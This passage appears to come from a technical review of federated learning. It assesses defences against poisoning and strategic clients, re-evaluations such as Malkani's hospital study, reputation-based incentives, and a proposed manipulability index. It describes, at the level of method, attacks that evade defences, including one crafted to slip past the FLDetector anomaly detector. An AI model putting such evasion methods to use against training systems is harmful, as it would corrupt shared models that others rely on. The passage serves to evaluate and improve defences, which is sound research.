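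Researchers who pick the best of many noisy results also overstate its reward. Suppose ten noise levels all have the same true reward and each measured mean has an independent standard error of 0.003. The highest of the ten means will on average be 0.0046 above the truth. If one of the ten levels is honesty, there is a 90% chance that another level will have the highest measured mean, although no client would gain by choosing it.

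A test that finds no gain has the same limits. If a client earns the same on average by sending noise as by behaving honestly, over ten runs of each, a true gain of 0.008 is still plausible, so the result shows at most that this one deviation gains less than about 0.008. That bound is over 200 times the gain estimated earlier for a single writer sending noise on FEMNIST.

### Defences under more realistic attacks

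Most tests of robustness concern attackers who want to damage the model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) objected that these tests let attackers control far too many clients. Earlier studies assumed 20% to 50%, but for Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, even a quarter of the clients would be 250 million phones. The paper considered 0.1% realistic for an attacker who can only corrupt the training data on devices, and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and changes their updates directly.

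In simulations with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, the server picked 25 to 50 per round. With plain averaging, corrupted data on 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and direct manipulation of updates by 0.01% of clients lowered it to 82.9%. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.3% with corrupted data and to 76.4% with direct manipulation. The paper's introduction and results section give conflicting figures for FEMNIST. Robust aggregation kept the accuracy loss to 1 percentage point or less, and capping the length of each update worked about as well as more elaborate rules.

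The results for plain averaging are weaker than they look, because Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. Under plain averaging, one compromised client can ruin the model at once by sending a very large update. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients compromised, the server picks a compromised client in about one round in 200. The chance that it picks none in 1,000 rounds is below 1%. The reported accuracy may therefore belong to a model from before the first attack, which a server could recover only if it had kept a copy. The choice of measure matters less for robust aggregation. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, two of the robust rules lost no accuracy.

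The low percentages also depend on how hard it is to take over other people's phones. A strategic client already controls its own updates, and every client may be strategic. In a consortium of nine firms, a single dishonest firm is 11% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues think direct manipulation is unlikely among such firms because they have contracts and professionally maintained software, but their experiments don't test what firms would choose to do.

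*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 50 papers tested their defences. About half gave all clients similar data, about 40% used only simple attacks such as random noise or flipped signs, and about 30% relied on MNIST. Only 4% reported how well the model worked for individual clients.

The researchers then retested three defences, usually with 20% of clients malicious. The trimmed mean, one of the three, lost less than 1% of accuracy under attack on MNIST with FedAvg, but on CIFAR-10 the drop reached 50%. Results also depended on how the researchers divided the data. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, accuracy under the same attack was 75% when groups of clients had similar data and 59% when every client had its own mixture. A stronger attack lowered the second figure to 51%. Without an attack, accuracy was about 85% in both cases.

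When data differ between clients, honest updates are further apart, so an attacker can more easily hide malicious updates among them. Some robust rules also discard honest but unusual updates as outliers. *ByzFL* (2025) describes a software library for testing defences. To address these problems, the library includes methods that make honest updates more alike before the server combines them.

Another of the three defences, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates deviate too much from the prediction. It caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without flagging an honest one, but it caught none on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues also designed an attack against this detector, and in all but one of the settings they tried, at least some malicious clients escaped detection. The original test results hold for the attacks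 used, but those attacks weren't designed with the detector in mind.

The training protocol also matters. In an earlier study, an attack on MNIST lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. When Khan and colleagues used FedAvg for 50 rounds, the same kind of attack lowered accuracy only from 98% to 96%. They attribute the smaller drop to FedAvg's faster training, which gives attackers less time. The settings differed in other ways, so the protocol may not explain the whole difference, but damage measured under FedSGD is an uncertain guide to damage under FedAvg.

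Researchers usually test a new defence alone against a few attacks. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes defences easier to compare by offering a common benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences. But all 15 attacks are designed to damage the model or plant hidden behaviour in it, so the benchmark doesn't cover clients that distort their updates to get a better model for themselves.

### Hospitals that attack or stay away

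*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) is the re-evaluation whose setting is closest to a small consortium. Malkani tested eight aggregation rules in 54,214 training runs, using data from four hospitals with heart patients, six regions with breast cancer patients and six centres with images of skin lesions. Each hospital or centre took a turn as the attacker.

When a large hospital attacks, the model gets worse both because the hospital sends harmful updates and because it stops contributing honest ones. Malkani separated these effects by also training without the attacker. These control runs still drew the absent hospital's random numbers, so the other hospitals trained on the same batches as before. The table shows losses in percentage points when the attacker is Cleveland, which holds 41% of the heart data, or centre 0, which holds 53% of the skin images. Larger hospitals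 get more weight only in the last row.

| Attacker | Aggregation | Loss from missing data | Further loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | Mean | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Cleveland | Median | 19.1 | −0.3 |
| Centre 0 | Mean | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Centre 0 | Median | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Centre 0 | Weighted median | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Accuracy fell by almost 19 points when the median was used against Cleveland, but the control runs show that nearly all of the loss came from the missing data and that the harmful updates did no extra damage. Without those runs, the median would appear to have failed. No way of combining updates can replace data that a hospital withholds, so a competitor that wanted the others to have a bad model could do much of the damage by staying away or sending something useless. Preventing this would require giving it a reason to contribute, such as payment for useful updates.

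The weighted median fails for a different reason. It weights each update in proportion to the hospital's data, so a hospital with more than half the data decides the result alone. If centre 0 is honest, the model is centre 0's model, and the other five centres lose at most 0.7 points on their own patients by leaving. Under other rules, a centre could lose up to 42 points by leaving. A defence that looks acceptable in an accuracy test can thus remove most clients' reason to take part.

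Malkani also found that a well-known attack, A Little Is Enough, can have no effect in small groups. The attacker sends an update shifted slightly from the average of the honest ones, and the size of the shift depends on the number of clients. With four or six clients and one attacker, the shift is zero, so the attacker sends the exact average of all the updates and any defence will appear to succeed. Malkani excluded these runs and added a version with a fixed shift of one standard deviation. On the heart data, this version lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under median aggregation, but by only 0.3 under mean aggregation. It also lowered average accuracy less than any other attack, so reporting only the average would have hidden the harm to that hospital.

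### Strategic clients that follow a script

A defence can also appear to withstand strategic clients because the clients in the test don't make any choices. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning*, report that their system works well with up to 60% strategic clients. The server gives each client a reputation score based on three things:

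- how well its update matches the direction of the combined update;
- how often it takes part;
- how steady the length of its updates is.

Clients with higher scores get more influence on the model and larger rewards. With 60% strategic clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.1%, compared with 70.2% for an earlier trust-based system. (The paper gives the same 77.1% for 40% strategic clients, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.)

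Cai and colleagues assume in their model that clients can adjust their behaviour to the rewards they observe. In the experiments, however, every strategic client followed one of four fixed scripts:

- do only 20% of the local training steps;
- skip half of the rounds at random;
- train honestly for the first 60 of 200 rounds, then do less;
- coordinate reduced training in groups of three to five.

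None of these clients reacted to its score. In all four scripts, the clients misbehave by doing less work, and an update from a client that trains too little still tends to point in a useful direction. Having 60% lazy clients is therefore much less dangerous than having 60% saboteurs. The scripts leave out exaggeration, although Cai and colleagues discuss clients that steer the trained model towards their own data. Their model of client behaviour excludes random noise by design.

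An experiment could test whether honesty is profitable by letting one client choose how many steps to train, from none to all of them, and comparing its rewards after subtracting the cost of training. If 60% of the steps earned nearly the full reward, a rational client would stop there. Cai and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when rewards are large enough, but how large depends on how much reputation a client loses by cheating, and a client that cheats carefully may lose very little.

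The published formula for the score doesn't match the results either. It weights three parts by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two parts can be at most 1, and the third is minus a variance, so it can't be above zero. No client could score more than 0.8, yet honest clients reportedly stay above 0.85. The code presumably rescales the parts in a way the paper doesn't describe, which makes it hard to calculate what an adaptive client would do.

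### The manipulability index

Kim and colleagues propose a number that would summarise how easily clients can game a system. They distinguish the metric, which the server measures and rewards, from welfare, which is what the system is supposed to achieve. For each possible deviation by one client, they calculate

[increase in the metric]₊ / ([increase in welfare]₊ + a small constant),

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The manipulability index is the largest value of this ratio over all clients and all deviations in the reference class, meaning those the analyst considers feasible.

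Suppose the constant is 0.01. A client that raises both the metric and welfare by 0.05 has a ratio of 0.05/0.06, or 0.83. A client that raises the metric by 0.05 without raising welfare has a ratio of 5, even if it reduces welfare, because the formula treats any reduction as zero. With a constant of 0.001, the second ratio would be 50, so values are comparable only when they are calculated with the same constant.

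Nobody can try every deviation, so Kim and colleagues suggest testing a family of them and reporting the largest ratio. That ratio is a lower bound on the index, apart from measurement error.

The study uses Fashion-MNIST, with 30 clients and 40 rounds. The server's metric is accuracy on five of the ten clothing classes, measured on a public set of images, and welfare is accuracy on the other five. In one scenario, nine of the clients drop the five welfare classes from their training data and overfit to the public images.

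| | All clients honest | Nine clients gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Metric (five public classes) | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| Welfare (the other five classes) | 89.8% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on all ten classes | 87.7% | 88.8% |

An operator who saw only the metric would think the model had improved a lot, even though welfare had fallen by 4%. Kim and colleagues call this relative loss the Price of Gaming.

Part of the improvement was real, though. Assuming the test set has equally many images of each class, accuracy on new images of the five public classes rose from 85.6% to about 91.4%. Accuracy on all ten classes also rose, so the gaming would have increased welfare if welfare had been defined as overall accuracy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of welfare is a value judgement.

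The study reports the Price of Gaming but no value for the index. The index can't be calculated from the table, because it applies to a single client and nine clients changed their behaviour together. The gaming clients also followed a fixed strategy, so the study shows that gaming can mislead an operator but not how much a client would choose to game.

A poor baseline can distort such measures. In another test on FEMNIST, with digits as the public metric and letters as welfare, one defence produced a negative Price of Gaming: accuracy on letters was 38% without an attack and 50% with one. A different defence reached 51% without an attack. Kim and colleagues explain that a negative value can mean the baseline was poor, for example because the defence suppresses useful honest updates.

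Reporting the index would still be useful, because researchers would have to say which deviations they had considered. "Honesty was best" would become "honesty was best among constant levels of zero-mean noise", and readers could see that the researchers had not considered scaling or changes over time. The index would be especially informative for systems such as Gauntlet, which pay clients according to a measured score.

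But the index doesn't measure whether dishonesty benefits the client. A competitor that adds noise to damage the shared model usually lowers both the metric and welfare. Its increase in the metric is zero, so its ratio is also zero, even if it gains a lot from its rivals' errors. For the games with noise and exaggeration, it would be more useful to report the largest gain in a client's own utility, with the reference class and an upper confidence limit. A result might then read: "No noise level up to 9 increased a single client's utility by more than 0.008."

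### When clients want something else

A small measured gain from adversarial behaviour is reassuring only if the researchers have correctly identified what clients want. The theory of Byzantine clients makes no assumption about what clients want, but its guarantees have a limit that adding more clients can't remove.

Suppose each honest client reports an estimate with a standard error of 0.01, and 10% of clients are Byzantine. The honest reports form a bell curve around the true value. The curves for true values of 0 and 0.0028 overlap by 89%. In either case, the Byzantine clients can choose reports that fill in what is missing from the other curve, so the server receives the same mixture of reports. Whatever value the server estimates, it will be wrong by at least 0.0014 in one of the two cases. With more clients, the server sees the mixture more precisely but still can't tell which case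 it is in. If 20% of clients are Byzantine, the unavoidable error rises to 0.0032.

This is why the term q/√n in the bound by Yin and colleagues, where q is the fraction of Byzantine clients, doesn't shrink as more clients join. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li proved a related result in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) for convex losses and clients that draw fresh data from the same source each round. After T rounds with m clients, the error is roughly

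1/√(mT) + q/√T,

and no method can do much better. Adding clients shrinks only the first term, while more rounds shrink both.

With payments, the error in the mean-estimation game can fall to that of fully honest clients, even if every client is strategic. The limit doesn't apply to payments only because the theory assumes that clients care about money. A client that doesn't care can still do harm at a known price. With ten clients and C = 0.025, a client that sends noise at level 10 pays a net 2 units and raises the expected error of every rival that trusts the server from 0.1 to 1.1, slightly more than if the rival worked alone. This damage is worth only 1 unit to a firm that values its rivals' errors as the model assumes, so the firm stays honest. A saboteur with another reason to want the damage can cause it for 2 units. Doubling C doubles this price but also doubles what honest clients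 with unusual data pay.
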